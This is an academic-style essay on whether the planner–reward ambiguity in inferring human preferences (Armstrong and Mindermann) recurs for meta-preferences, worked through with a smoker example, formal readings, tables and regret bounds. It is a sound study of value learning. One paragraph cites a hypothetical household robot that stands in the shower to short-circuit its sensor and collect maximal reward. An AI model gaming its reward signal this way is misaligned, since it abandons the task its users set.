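# Whether the planner–reward ambiguity recurs for meta-preferences

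## What is the ambiguity, and why turn to meta-preferences?

The planner–reward ambiguity is a problem in inferring what a person wants from their behaviour. Behaviour depends both on what the person wants and on how well they pursue it, but an observer sees only the behaviour. A man who never saves money may care little about saving, or he may care a great deal but handle money badly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalised the problem mathematically and proved that observation alone cannot resolve it. They wrote for researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that tries to infer a person's goals from their actions, but the result also holds when one person judges another.

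One proposed way to resolve the ambiguity is to consult people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about which preferences to have or act on. Whether that helps depends on whether meta-preferences are ambiguous in the same way.

### Policies, planners and rewards

Suppose Nora smokes a cigarette every evening after dinner. Her policy specifies what she would do and say in every situation, including what she would do on evenings when the shop is shut and what she would tell a doctor who asked about her smoking. A reward is a function that scores each action in each situation by how much she wants it, from −1 to 1 in Armstrong and Mindermann's version. A planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The planner contains all of Nora's rationality, biases and slips.

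Let π be the policy, R the reward and p the planner. The pair (p, R) is a decomposition of π, or a reading of Nora, when p(R) = π, which means that a person with those wants and that way of pursuing them would behave exactly as Nora does. On one reading, she values the cigarette above the harm it does her, and plans well. On another, she values her health more, but her planner fails when she has cravings after dinner. Both readings match what she did on every recorded evening.

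Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer fully knows the policy and the environment, so the ambiguity doesn't come from having watched Nora too briefly. They also assume that policies are deterministic and depend only on the present state. This is less restrictive than it sounds, since a state can include the whole history up to that point.

By their Theorem 1, for every policy π and every reward R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. The theorem also shows that if a planner can produce π, some reward makes it do so. Suppose Nora smokes and never collects stamps. Some planner still produces her actual behaviour from a reward that values only stamp collecting. Her behaviour therefore places no restriction on what she wants.

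Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial. Its importance lies in what an observer would need in order to escape it. To judge how likely Nora's behaviour is, given a certain reward, one has to add up over all planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p)

Someone has to supply the last factor, the probability of each planner before any observation. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to Hume's point that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is without a further premise.

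Researchers already knew of a milder ambiguity, which arises even when the observer knows the planner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) covers the standard case, in which the person chooses better actions with higher probability. Her behaviour still doesn't fully determine her reward. Suppose we assign every state an arbitrary number. If we add to each action's reward the expected number of the next state, discounted for the delay, and subtract the number of the current state, the reward changes but her policy stays the same. More varied observation can reduce this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that two rewards that produce the same policy in one environment can produce different policies in another, where the same actions have different effects. Varied observation doesn't resolve the ambiguity in Theorem 1, because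 a planner that ignores its input can also match whatever Nora does in the new environment.

An assistant, human or artificial, that acts on Nora's behalf without knowing her reward may serve her very badly. Its regret is the gap between the most she could have got, measured by her true reward, and what the assistant's actions get her. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues had proved for corrupted reward signals. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half of the greatest regret that any course of action could incur. Nora's behaviour is compatible with every reward, so it cannot rule out that this one is hers.

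### Readings that fit trivially

Some decompositions fit a person's policy but give no insight into the person. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three of these degenerate decompositions, and a fourth pair that reverses the sign of whichever decomposition one starts with.

| Pair | Planner | Reward | Nora, on this reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Returns π whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | She wants nothing and smokes all the same |
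| Greedy | Picks the action with the highest immediate score | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants exactly what she does and never errs |
| Anti-greedy | Picks the action with the lowest immediate score | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to avoid everything she does and errs at every step |
| Sign-reversed | −p, which flips the sign of its input and then applies p | −R | She wants the opposite of what the original reading ascribes to her, and pursues it backwards |

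To check the last row, define −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so if (p, R) fits Nora, (−p, −R) fits her just as well. A sensible reading on which she values her health therefore fits her no better than one on which she values illness and is systematically bad at getting it.

Competing readings of the same behavior can all look plausible. Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* describes a simple agent that starts by pressing one button and changes to a second, or back again, whenever an outsider presses a switch. Perhaps the agent wants to press the first button, and the switch overrides its will, much as coercive brain surgery would. Perhaps it wants to press the second, and the switch frees it from a constraint. Or perhaps it is rational throughout, and the switch changes which button it enjoys pressing. All three accounts make sense of the agent and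 predict the same presses.

### Why simplicity does not remove them

A natural reply is that good observers prefer simple hypotheses, and that this preference will rule out the strange pairs. This reply works against many similar results. Armstrong and Mindermann tested it using Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object.

Two short instructions can turn the simplest decomposition of Nora's policy π, whatever it is, into any of the three degenerate pairs. The first applies the planner to the reward, which yields π. The second builds the degenerate pair from π. The indifferent pair, for example, needs only a planner that always returns π and a reward of zero. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most a small constant longer than the simplest decomposition, so all three are close to the minimum. Flipping two signs also takes only a short instruction,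 so the sign-reversed pair is about as complex as the pair it came from, and simplicity barely distinguishes a sensible reward from its exact opposite.

Program length depends on the programming language, and one could rig a language so that the sensible reading has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict these results to languages that can express the basic operations briefly. They also tried measures that count running time as well as length. The indifferent pair still comes out near the minimum, and so do the greedy and anti-greedy pairs if the planner has access to the program that computes the reward. Another suggestion, requiring planner and reward to be about equally complex, would exclude the three pairs in the table. They reply that it should still admit hybrids that treat Nora as indifferent in some situations and as greedy in the rest. An editor's note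 on Armstrong's post cautions that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly carry over to every technique that machine learning uses to favour simple models, though the editor expects those to fail as well.

The claims so far have been proved. Armstrong and Mindermann also believe that sensible decompositions, the ones that match human judgements about who is being irrational and when, are much more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a preference for simplicity would steer an observer away from the right answer. Their informal summary doesn't separate this claim from the proved ones, but in the body of the paper they label it a conjecture and support it with qualitative arguments.

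One argument starts from anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to shift what people will pay. A full account of a person has to state how strongly she anchors, why she anchors more for chocolate than for wine, and the same for every other bias. A second argument is that people judge behaviour differently. Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested a famous puzzle about risky choices, their subjects disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Since different judges would decompose the same policy differently, any particular decomposition seems to contain information that the policy lacks. Finally, people have long looked for a simple rule for inferring preferences from behaviour and have not found one.

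These arguments make it plausible that the sensible reading is complicated, but Nora's policy is complicated too, and the sensible reading might still be the shortest way to generate it. The conjecture is open to doubt for this reason. If her brain really does contain something like that planner and that reward, the shortest program for her behaviour may use them. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because one would have to build them out of a policy that the sensible pair generates. Even then, simplicity would favour the sensible pair only slightly, because the proved results keep the degenerate and sign-reversed pairs within a few bits of the best one. Such a small difference gives little protection against choosing a reward that is the exact negative of what Nora wants.

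### Normative assumptions

People still judge each other's wants and mistakes, and often agree, even though Theorem 1 applies to them as much as to any machine. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the planner or the reward that observation cannot supply and that select among decompositions. One example is that a person's expressions of regret are accurate. Another, which many methods in the field take for granted, is that she chooses well apart from random noise. One might also give more weight to planners that would serve a randomly drawn reward well, which counts against a planner that ignores its input. That assumption seems sensible, but nothing in Nora's behaviour establishes it.

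More recent methods still need such a premise. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) infer a person's reward while she is still learning, without requiring that she already act close to optimally. They instead assume a model of how she learns, and they show that no guarantee of success is possible for some versions of the task.

Armstrong and a commenter on his post disagreed about how much an observer has to assume. The commenter thought that a few obvious tests would rule out most of the wrong rewards. The commenter had used a kitchen knife to make a sandwich when self-injury was equally possible, and argued that this excludes any reading on which injury was the goal. Armstrong replied that rejecting a single reward takes at most one bit of information, but that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the sensible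 one. An observer who added enough tests to exclude them all would in effect have written in the sensible reward by hand. The commenter still thought that simple constraints might be enough, but neither of them claimed that behaviour alone could identify the sensible reward.

*Normative assumptions*, a post on the same formalism, illustrates these assumptions with a thought experiment. A shopper hears a high but irrelevant number and offers more for a product. Almost everyone calls this a bias. If the vendor instead compliments the shopper, with the same effect on the offer, the verdict is less clear. If that exchange is also broadcast to the world, the higher offer begins to look perfectly rational. The behaviour is the same each time, but we judge it differently because we think reputation matters to people, compliments matter to some extent, and random numbers don't. A reader of the post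 added that somebody who enjoyed anchoring on numbers could pay extra for the pleasure without making a mistake. We think nobody is like this, but we didn't learn that from observing shoppers' offers.

### Preferences about preferences

If the missing assumptions concern what matters to a person, she seems the obvious one to ask, since people have opinions about their own wants. A first-order preference is about the world or one's actions, such as wanting a cigarette. A meta-preference is about one's own preferences, such as wishing not to want cigarettes.

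Someone who wants to be more generous has a meta-preference about the strength of one particular concern. Someone who wants her preferences to be consistent has a meta-preference about how they all fit together, without favouring any of them. A person may also want to believe whatever a good argument supports. When the argument is about what is worth caring about, this is a conditional meta-preference, because what she approves of wanting depends on arguments she may not have heard yet. Such conditions are common. A campaigner may want to give up her cause if it turns out to lead to disaster, and a believer may want to keep his faith against all evidence unless his friends abandon it. Whether a preference counts as conditional often depends on how it is described. For example, a taste for chocolate can also be described as a taste for delicious things combined with the discovery that chocolate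 is delicious.

Meta-preferences differ from ordinary conflicts between desires. A woman may want to give money to her brother and also want to keep it for a holiday. Both desires are about what happens to the money, and a pay rise would satisfy both. If she also wishes she were more generous, the pay rise wouldn't satisfy that wish, because it is about her own character. She could have that wish even if she never had to choose between her brother and the holiday. A person can also be torn between two desires and be content to have both.

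Meta-preferences seem to offer a way to resolve the ambiguity because they appear to be the person's own judgements. An outside observer who calls Nora's smoking a mistake may be importing his own ideas about health. When Nora wishes that she did not want cigarettes, she appears to make that judgement herself, and to favour the reading on which her planner gives way to cravings. According to *Normative assumptions*, regret is one of the main reasons people ascribe particular rewards to themselves, usually the opposite of whatever they regret. When people regret the decision itself, for example because they knew at the time that it was wrong, they come to see themselves as partly irrational. An observer who trusted such signals could rule out both the sign-reversed reading of Nora and the greedy reading, on which she never errs. Armstrong later gave meta-preferences a formal role in a programme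 for building a utility function from a person's preferences.

An observer can learn of Nora's wish only through what she says and does, and her policy already includes everything she would say and do. The post raises a version of this worry about a plan to train a machine on human statements, using other human statements to identify which of them are lies. It describes this as "just asking humans again, at a meta level". A person who can mislead others about what she wants can also mislead them about what she approves of wanting, and she can be wrong about either. Theorem 1 concerns first-order rewards, and extending it to meta-preferences takes some care. The question is whether Nora's regrets, resolutions and remarks about herself settle which wants she approves of, or whether an observer can explain them, too, by pairing almost any set of approvals with a suitable account of how she expresses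 them.

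## Does the theorem apply to meta-preferences as it stands?

The ambiguity recurs, the argument goes, because an observer knows Nora's meta-preferences only through her policy, which includes her remarks about herself, and Theorem 1 holds for every policy. Her policy is therefore compatible with every reward, including rewards that favour wanting cigarettes and rewards that favour not wanting them, and her remarks don't help the observer tell which reward is hers.

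Someone who hopes meta-preferences will help could resist this by claiming that we have some other access to them, or that speech differs from other actions. A critic could also accept that we have no other access and that speech is no different, but deny that Theorem 1 covers approving of a want.

### What counts as evidence of a meta-preference

In a short talk, *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner also uses the example of a smoker and lists three things we might mean by saying that he wants to quit. We might mean that he would take a pill that stopped him from smoking if offered one, that he has certain emotions and ways of talking that go with wanting to quit, or that, if he were training a very capable AI, he would try to change its code so that it did not count smoking among his real preferences. Steiner finds that these share a pattern but no essence. He concludes that meta-preferences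 are a subset of preferences, which are themselves a pattern in our behaviour and thoughts.

The policy includes choices, such as taking the pill or changing the code, and speech, such as talking about quitting. It covers what the smoker would do if somebody offered him the pill, even if nobody ever does. It includes his emotions and thoughts only so far as they would show in what he says or does. If a thought left a trace in his brain but made no difference to his behaviour in any situation, it would be a kind of evidence that Theorem 1 does not cover.

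The signs on this list can also disagree. A smoker may often talk of quitting and still refuse the pill. An observer then has to decide which sign counts before applying the theorem. Economists, who have long inferred preferences from choices, face a similar step. *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) lists both the Axiom of Revealed Preference and an Axiom of Revealed Meta-Preferences as premises.

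### The objection from speech

Saying "I wish I did not want cigarettes" is something Nora does, just as lighting a cigarette is, but by saying it she also makes a claim about her wants. A commenter on Armstrong's post similarly said that a human, unlike the simple agent that presses buttons, can consider a statement about herself, or about a reward she might have, and approve or disapprove of it. The commenter did not think that one should simply pick the reward she approves of, but suggested that something along those lines could be useful.

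A small model in *Normative assumptions* helps to test the objection. A person has an even chance of receiving a sword or an iPhone. Afterwards she says either that she is happy with the gift or that she is unhappy with it. The model begins by treating these remarks as pure "speech acts" with no meaning of their own, which she may simply like or dislike making. Her reward has four weights:

- α is how much more she values the sword than the iPhone.
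- β is how much she likes saying "happy" rather than "unhappy", whichever gift she gets.
- γ is an addition to β that applies after she gets the sword.
- δ is an addition to β that applies after she gets the iPhone.

Suppose she says "happy" after the sword and "unhappy" after the iPhone. If she is fully rational, then β + γ ≥ 0 and β + δ ≤ 0. If she is fully anti-rational and always does what she wants least, both inequalities reverse. Neither case restricts α. She did not choose the gift, so her remark is the only evidence about α, and an observer who treats the remark as just another action learns nothing about α.

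If we add the normative assumption that expressions of regret are accurate, then α ≥ 0, so she values the sword at least as much as the iPhone. The meaning of her words therefore matters only once someone assumes that they are true. Even this assumption doesn't rule out the anti-rational reading, in which she wants the sword, wants to lie about it, and is so bad at lying that she tells the truth.

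Knowing the language does not supply the missing assumption. An observer who knows English knows what would make Nora's sentence true. But whether she says it because it is true depends on how her wants lead to her words, which is a fact about her planner.

A defender of the objection could go further and argue that nobody can learn a language without assuming that its speakers mostly say what is true. A learner has to match sentences to circumstances, which works only if people tend to say "it is raining" when it rains. If so, anyone who understands Nora has already assumed that most of what she says is true. But this would still be an assumption, even if an unavoidable one, and it would cover her speech as a whole. We could understand someone who was reliable about the weather and the date but wrong about her own motives.

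The observer can also check independently what Nora says about the weather, but not what she says about her wants. If she says that it is raining, he can look out of the window, and after enough checks he will know how far to trust her on the subject. To get round this difficulty with wants, *Using lying to detect human values* proposes training a machine to detect lies about facts and then applying it to statements about values. The idea is that our own values feel like facts to us, so lying about them should trigger the same responses as lying about facts. The post calls this resemblance a normative assumption. It is plausible, but no number of checks on factual statements could confirm it. The detector would also miss honest mistakes about what one values.

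One could ask Nora's friends whether she means what she says, but as *Normative assumptions* points out, this uses some people's biases and statements to assess those of others. Theorem 1 also applies to each friend. The objection from speech therefore identifies a natural premise to add, but Nora's policy does not contain it.

### Wants as part of the state

One way to formalise meta-preferences is to treat them as preferences about one part of the world, the person herself. This flat version leaves Armstrong and Mindermann's set-up unchanged. The state has to describe Nora as well as her surroundings, and the set-up allows this because a state can record her whole history, including anything that has changed her.

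Armstrong and Mindermann do something similar in an appendix on manipulation. They add a two-valued variable to every state, and its only effect is to change which policy the person follows. Suppose Nora's state contains such a variable and a pill against cravings changes its value. She smokes after dinner until she takes the pill, and then she stops. Since a reward scores states as well as actions, it can give a higher score to an evening without the craving than to an otherwise identical evening with it. If Nora has that reward, she prefers not to want cigarettes.

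Theorem 1 now applies as stated. The enlarged states are still states, asking for the pill is still an action, and for any reward over these states some planner returns Nora's actual policy. Suppose she asks her doctor for the pill, takes it, and says afterwards that she is glad. Perhaps she wanted to be free of cigarettes all along, and the pill removed an obstacle. Perhaps she wanted to smoke all along, asked for the pill by mistake, and now says she is glad only because the pill has overridden her. Or perhaps she has been rational throughout, with a reward that favours smoking before the pill, abstaining after it, and taking it in between.

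Here, unlike in the case of the agent with the buttons, the person herself asks for the change. Her request seems to deserve more weight than an outsider's decision to press a switch. In the flat version, however, her request is just one more action. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination.

The flat version puts Nora's liking for cigarettes, her concern for her health and her dislike of being someone who craves into a single reward. She weighs them against each other as she might weigh the taste of a meal against its price. The weakness of this version is that nothing marks her dislike of craving as a judgment on the other two, although people turn to meta-preferences because they seem to be such judgments. If the ambiguity recurred only because the formalism left this out, a critic could fairly blame the formalism.

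### A separate layer for approval

The layered version gives these verdicts a function of their own. A meta-reward M assigns a number to each possible first-order reward, according to how much Nora approves of having it. A meta-planner q turns M into her higher-level behaviour σ, which consists of her answers about herself, her commitments and her regrets. Let π₀ be the rest of her policy. A layered reading of Nora then has four parts, (p, R, q, M), and it fits her when

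p(R) = π₀ and q(M) = σ.

Some actions could belong to either part of the policy. Throwing away a full packet of cigarettes, for example, is both an ordinary action and a commitment. The argument works whichever part we assign such actions to.

For every reward R and meta-reward M, there are a planner p and a meta-planner q that fit. To prove this, let p return π₀ for every reward and let q return σ for every meta-reward. This result directly extends Theorem 1, using its trivial proof twice, but Armstrong and Mindermann do not state it.

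Suppose we link the two layers by adding the strong assumption that Nora's own first-order reward R is the one that M ranks highest. This excludes many combinations of R and M, but it doesn't exclude any R. For example, let R value only stamp collecting, let M rank it above every other reward, and let p and q ignore their inputs as before. This reading fits everything that Nora does and says, and it satisfies the assumption. She has never mentioned stamps, but on this reading that is because of how q works. The same construction works for any other reward, so every first-order reward remains possible, and each can be the one she most approves of.

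Letting the layers interact doesn't remove the ambiguity either. They surely interact in real people. Nora's disapproval may lead her to smoke less, and a craving may affect what she says about herself. We can allow for this by replacing p and q with a single planner that takes R and M together and returns the whole policy. But a planner that ignores both inputs still fits the policy.

It is reasonable to object that nobody's mind works like this, since what Nora says about herself must have something to do with what she approves of. But this is a claim about q, and σ excludes only those meta-planners that could not produce σ from any meta-reward. Any stronger conclusion about q requires a premise about how approvals lead to words, such as the sincerity assumption that Nora reports M correctly.

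Armstrong and Mindermann come close to the recurrence argument in a different way, when they consider relying on a person's own assessment of her rationality. They object that people's judgements about their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions. In the layered version, σ already includes what Nora would say under each ordering, so the observer has data on this variation, but he still has to choose which of her answers to count.

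### Simplicity and the reversed reading

Including Nora's remarks about herself does not make simplicity any more useful for choosing between readings. In the flat version, the earlier results apply unchanged because they hold for any policy. The degenerate readings become stranger, but each is still at most a small constant longer than the simplest reading of her whole policy. On the greedy reading, Nora wants to say that she wishes she did not want cigarettes, and a moment later she wants to light one. On the anti-greedy reading, she wants to avoid both. On the indifferent reading, she wants nothing, so the remark doesn't express a wish.

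The layered version needs a few more steps. We start from the simplest layered reading that fits Nora and apply p to R and q to M, which yields π₀ and σ. We then build any of the three degenerate pairs from π₀, let q always return σ, and set M to zero everywhere. On this new reading, Nora approves equally of every reward, so no reward ranks above the one the reading ascribes to her. To make that reward her unique favourite, we can have M score every reward by how close it is to that one, which takes only a short additional instruction. The extra length does not depend on Nora, so it would be the same even if she filled a thousand pages of a diary with regrets.

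Sign reversal, which replaces R by −R and p by −p, still gives π₀. But if M is unchanged, it still ranks R highest, so this reading describes a woman who has the reward −R and approves of having R. The linking assumption would exclude this reading, so at this point meta-preferences seem to help in the way people hoped.

Reversing the sign of M does not rescue the reading, because −M ranks highest whichever reward Nora approves of least. That might be a love of cruelty and have nothing to do with −R. What rescues it is a meta-reward M′ that scores each reward as M scored its opposite:

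M′(X) = M(−X) for every reward X.

Since M′(−R) = M(R), if M ranks R highest then M′ ranks −R highest. The meta-planner has to change as well, so let q′ make the same substitution in its meta-reward and then apply q. Making the substitution twice restores the original, so q′(M′) = q(M) = σ. The reading (−p, −R, q′, M′) therefore fits everything Nora does and says, and on this reading, too, she has the reward she most approves of having. The changes add only a small fixed number of bits to the reading's description.

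Suppose that on the original reading Nora values her health, approves of valuing it, says so when asked, and smokes because of her cravings. On the reversed reading she values illness and approves of valuing it. She describes her approvals as the opposite of what they are, and she is so bad at pursuing illness that she mostly stays well. On both readings she says "I wish I did not want cigarettes".

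Requiring a meta-planner to respond to Nora's approvals doesn't exclude q′, which responds to them just as much as q does. Under q′, if her approvals changed, her words would change too, but they would still misreport her approvals. To exclude q′, an observer has to assume that her words report her approvals correctly, or at least don't systematically reverse them.

### How badly an assistant could serve her

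Two rewards that predict the same behaviour keep the same relative probability whatever we observe, but acting on them can have very different results. In physics, the choice between equivalent theories often makes no practical difference. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory on which tiny invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No evidence could change the relative probability of that theory and general relativity, but either would serve for making predictions.

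A reader of the post gave the example of someone who drinks coffee and has never tried heroin. Her mistake may be drinking coffee, and she would like help to drink less. Or it may be avoiding heroin, because if she tried it she would be happy and would behave as if she wanted it. Most of us would reject the second explanation because she does not want to become a person who wants heroin. But that is a meta-preference, and on the layered version her behaviour establishes neither it nor her first-order preferences.

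The regret bound measures how much an assistant could get wrong. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved it in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* for agents that learn from a reward signal that may be false. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum observed reward. They model such errors with a corruption function, which turns the true reward in each state into the reward that the robot observes. If any true reward and any corruption function are possible, the robot cannot know whether to stay in the shower or leave and bake cakes, because the reward for showers might be real and the reward for cakes false.

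Their proof compares one possible world with its mirror image. Rewards in their model lie between 0 and 1, and in the mirror world every true reward r becomes 1 − r. The corruption function changes to compensate, so the robot observes the same thing in both worlds and acts the same way. The more true reward it collects in one world, the less it collects in the other.

In Nora's case, the mirror images are R and −R. Suppose an assistant's best plan is worth 8 by R, its worst is worth −4, and it chooses one worth 5. If her reward is R, the regret is 8 − 5 = 3. If her reward is −R, the chosen plan is worth −5 and the best available plan is worth 4, so the regret is 9. For a plan worth v by R, the two regrets are 8 − v and 4 + v, which always add up to 12, so at least one of them must be 6 or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between the best and worst plans gives the general bound of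 half the greatest possible regret.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) includes a case with two states, where one possible reward assigns value only to the first state and the other only to the second. To protect itself against the worst case, an agent can do no better than alternate between the states, which loses half of the attainable value whichever reward is true.

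A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's conference submission thought their use of the bound contained little that was new, arguing that a planner we assume nothing about plays the same role as a corruption function we assume nothing about. The comparison also fits the meta-planner, which turns Nora's approvals into remarks much as a faulty sensor turns true rewards into readings. An observer who consults her meta-preferences is using a second instrument, and he knows no more about its faults than about those of the first.

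The proof needs only R and −R, so to lower the bound, higher-level evidence would have to exclude at least one of the two for every reward R with the widest gap between best and worst plans. The reversed layered reading shows that σ cannot do this without a premise about q, so the bound is unchanged. If an added premise did this but left other pairs of opposite rewards intact, the assistant's worst regret would still be at least half the widest gap among the remaining pairs.

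The bound concerns the worst case and doesn't imply that −R is likely. An assistant that considers −R very unlikely can expect to do well by acting on R. But it can't have learned from Nora's behaviour that −R is less likely than R, because the two readings predict the same behaviour, including everything she says about herself.

### Limits of these results

The observer in these results knows Nora's entire policy, including what she would say in situations that never arise. Real observers know much less, but this doesn't help them find her reward, since any reading that fits the full policy also fits every part of it. They can, however, use meta-preferences to learn about her policy, which the idealised observer has no need to do. A friend who hears Nora say that she wishes she did not want cigarettes can guess that she would accept the pill and would not welcome a lighter as a present.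 Meta-preferences can therefore be very informative in daily life without reducing the ambiguity, because an observer who already knew the policy would learn nothing from the same remark.

The simplicity results also depend on a programming language that can express the constructions briefly. Armstrong and Mindermann call a language reasonable if the additional length stays below a suitably low constant, whose size they leave to intuition. The same reviewer had objected that their draft set no upper limit on the constant. The number of programs grows exponentially with their length, so if the constant is large, a huge number of readings count as close to the simplest. The layered constructions involve more steps than the original ones, which makes this objection slightly stronger, but the steps are few and elementary, such as applying a function or reversing a sign, and ordinary programming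 languages express them briefly. Neither the layered form of Theorem 1 nor the regret bound depends on program length.

Finally, these results all concern what Nora would do in each situation and leave out how her brain produces that behavior. In his informal version of the theorem, Armstrong lets the observer examine even the person's brain wiring, but only to learn her policy. Two brains could produce the same policy by different processes. One might contain something that corresponds to R and M, and the other something that corresponds to −R and M′. An observer who could tell these brains apart would have evidence that both the flat and layered versions leave out, though he would still have to decide which process counts as approval.

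## When does higher-level data narrow the possible readings?

The results so far allow any planner, however strange. Real observers consider only a few, and what a person says about herself can rule some of them out. Suppose a friend cannot tell whether Nora is a contented smoker or a reluctant one. Both would smoke after dinner, so he would learn nothing by watching her for another month. But reluctant smokers often say "I wish I didn't want to", and contented ones seldom do, so he seems to learn something new when Nora says it.

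A new kind of measurement can provide information that an old kind lacks. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged, over 31,854 trials, which of two rotated bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice gave 0.33 bits about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time gave 0.035 bits about how much closer it was, because people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

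Xing could establish what response times indicate because the experimenter had set the angles. Nobody has a similar record of Nora's wants, so her friend needs two assumptions to infer them from her remark. The sincerity assumption lets him infer that she disapproves of wanting cigarettes. The linking assumption then lets him infer from her disapproval which first-order reward counts as her own. In the simplest version, it is the one she approves of having.

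### Counting the readings of a smoker

To see what each assumption does, suppose Nora either likes or dislikes smoking, and her planner is one of three kinds. A rational planner makes her smoke if she likes it and abstain if she dislikes it, a reversed planner does the opposite, and a habit-driven planner makes her smoke either way.

| Reward | Rational planner | Reversed planner | Habit-driven planner |
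|---|---|---|---|
| Likes smoking | Smokes | Abstains | Smokes |
| Dislikes smoking | Abstains | Smokes | Smokes |

Nora smokes, so four of the six pairs fit. Two of them have her liking it and two have her disliking it.

At the higher level, she either approves of liking smoking or wishes she didn't like it. Her speech is sincere, contrary (she says the opposite of her real view) or scripted (she always says "I wish I didn't want to").

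| Meta-reward | Sincere speech | Contrary speech | Scripted speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves of the liking | "I'm glad I want to" | "I wish I didn't want to" | "I wish I didn't want to" |
| Wishes to be without it | "I wish I didn't want to" | "I'm glad I want to" | "I wish I didn't want to" |

Nora says she wishes she didn't want to smoke, and again four of the six pairs fit. Any of the four first-level pairs can go with any of the four higher-level pairs, so the layered version allows 16 readings. She likes smoking in eight of them and dislikes it in the other eight.

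| What the observer assumes | Readings left | Likes smoking | Dislikes smoking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Sincere speech | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| The link | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Sincere speech and the link | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Contrary speech and the link | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Scripted speech and the link | 4 | 2 | 2 |

If we assume only that Nora speaks sincerely, we learn that she wishes she didn't have the liking. This removes 12 readings, but nothing connects her wish to her reward, so the remaining four divide evenly. If we assume only the link, her reward must match her approvals, but we don't know what she approves of. This removes half the readings, and the rest again divide evenly.

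With both assumptions, two readings remain. In both, Nora dislikes smoking, and she smokes either from habit or because she does the opposite of what she wants. If we instead combine the link with contrary speech, two readings also remain, but in both she likes smoking. The observer narrows 16 readings to two from the same data each time, and his assumption about her speech determines which two remain.

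The sincerity assumption can be slightly weaker. The observer need only assume that Nora's remark is true, whether or not she makes it because it is true. This also allows for a scripted speaker who happens to wish to be without the liking. Together with the link, the weaker assumption leaves four readings instead of two, and Nora still dislikes smoking on all of them.

Economists also have to assume one part of a person's make-up to infer another. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives an example in which such an assumption is easy to defend. A serving player gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. If researchers take that reward as known and put reasonable restrictions on the player's beliefs, they can estimate those beliefs from how the player serves. They know what the player is trying to do from the rules of the game, but they have no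 such rules for Nora's evenings.

### When the observer is unsure

Nora's friend can be unsure whether she is sincere. Suppose he thinks there is a 70% chance that her speech is sincere, 10% that it is contrary and 20% that it is scripted. He also thinks there is a 60% chance that her planner is rational, 10% that it is reversed and 30% that it is habit-driven. Before seeing or hearing anything, he thinks she is as likely to like smoking as to dislike it, and he treats these questions as independent, apart from the link.

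If she dislikes smoking, she smokes only if her planner is reversed or habit-driven, which has probability 0.4. If she likes it, she smokes if her planner is rational or habit-driven, which has probability 0.9. Seeing her smoke therefore lowers his probability that she dislikes it from 50% to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.9), or about 31%.

Her remark changes this only if he accepts the link. Under the link, if Nora dislikes smoking, she also wants not to like it, so she makes the remark if she is sincere or scripted, which has probability 0.9. If she likes smoking, she makes it if she is contrary or scripted, which has probability 0.3. The remark therefore triples the odds that she dislikes smoking, raising his probability from 31% to 57%.

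A second friend trusts Nora's speech just as much but thinks people are more rational. He gives the rational planner 80% and the other two 10% each. Her remark triples the odds for him too, but raises his probability only from 18% to 40%, so he still thinks she probably likes smoking. Both friends have read the evidence correctly but disagree about planners, and they can't determine who is right from her smoking or her remark.

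The multiplier depends on how much more likely sincere speech is than contrary speech. If the friends thought the two equally likely, the multiplier would be one and the remark would make no difference. The multiplier also falls towards one as scripted speech becomes more likely, because a scripted speaker would say the same thing whatever she approved of.

Xing proves a more general result for people who repeatedly choose between two options. In the model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one option over the other is

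ℓ = η + βΔ,

where Δ is how much better the person would judge that option to be after full consideration, β is how much attention she pays to the difference, and η is a default, such as a tendency to pick whatever comes first. Attention can be zero but never negative. If the defaults can take any value, every possible reward fits the choices. If the defaults are all zero, only rewards that agree with the direction of her usual choices fit, though the size of each difference remains open.

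We can apply the same equation to Nora's answers. Suppose she says "I wish I didn't want to" nine times out of ten when asked, so that ℓ is about 2.2. If β is 1 and she has no default, Δ is also 2.2, and she wishes she didn't have the liking. But if β is 1 and her default is 4.4, perhaps because people expect smokers to talk like this, then Δ is −2.2 and she approves of it. Asking her a thousand more times would let us estimate ℓ more precisely, but not tell us how to divide it between η and βΔ. In scripted speech, β is zero and her answers come entirely from the default. Contrary speech would need a negative β, which Xing's model excludes by assumption.

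### What the link decides

Even if Nora is sincere, the linking assumption is hard to defend as a description of her. "I wish I didn't want to" implies that she does want to smoke. The linking assumption rules out the most natural reading of the sentence, which is that she likes smoking, smokes because she likes it, and wishes she didn't like it.

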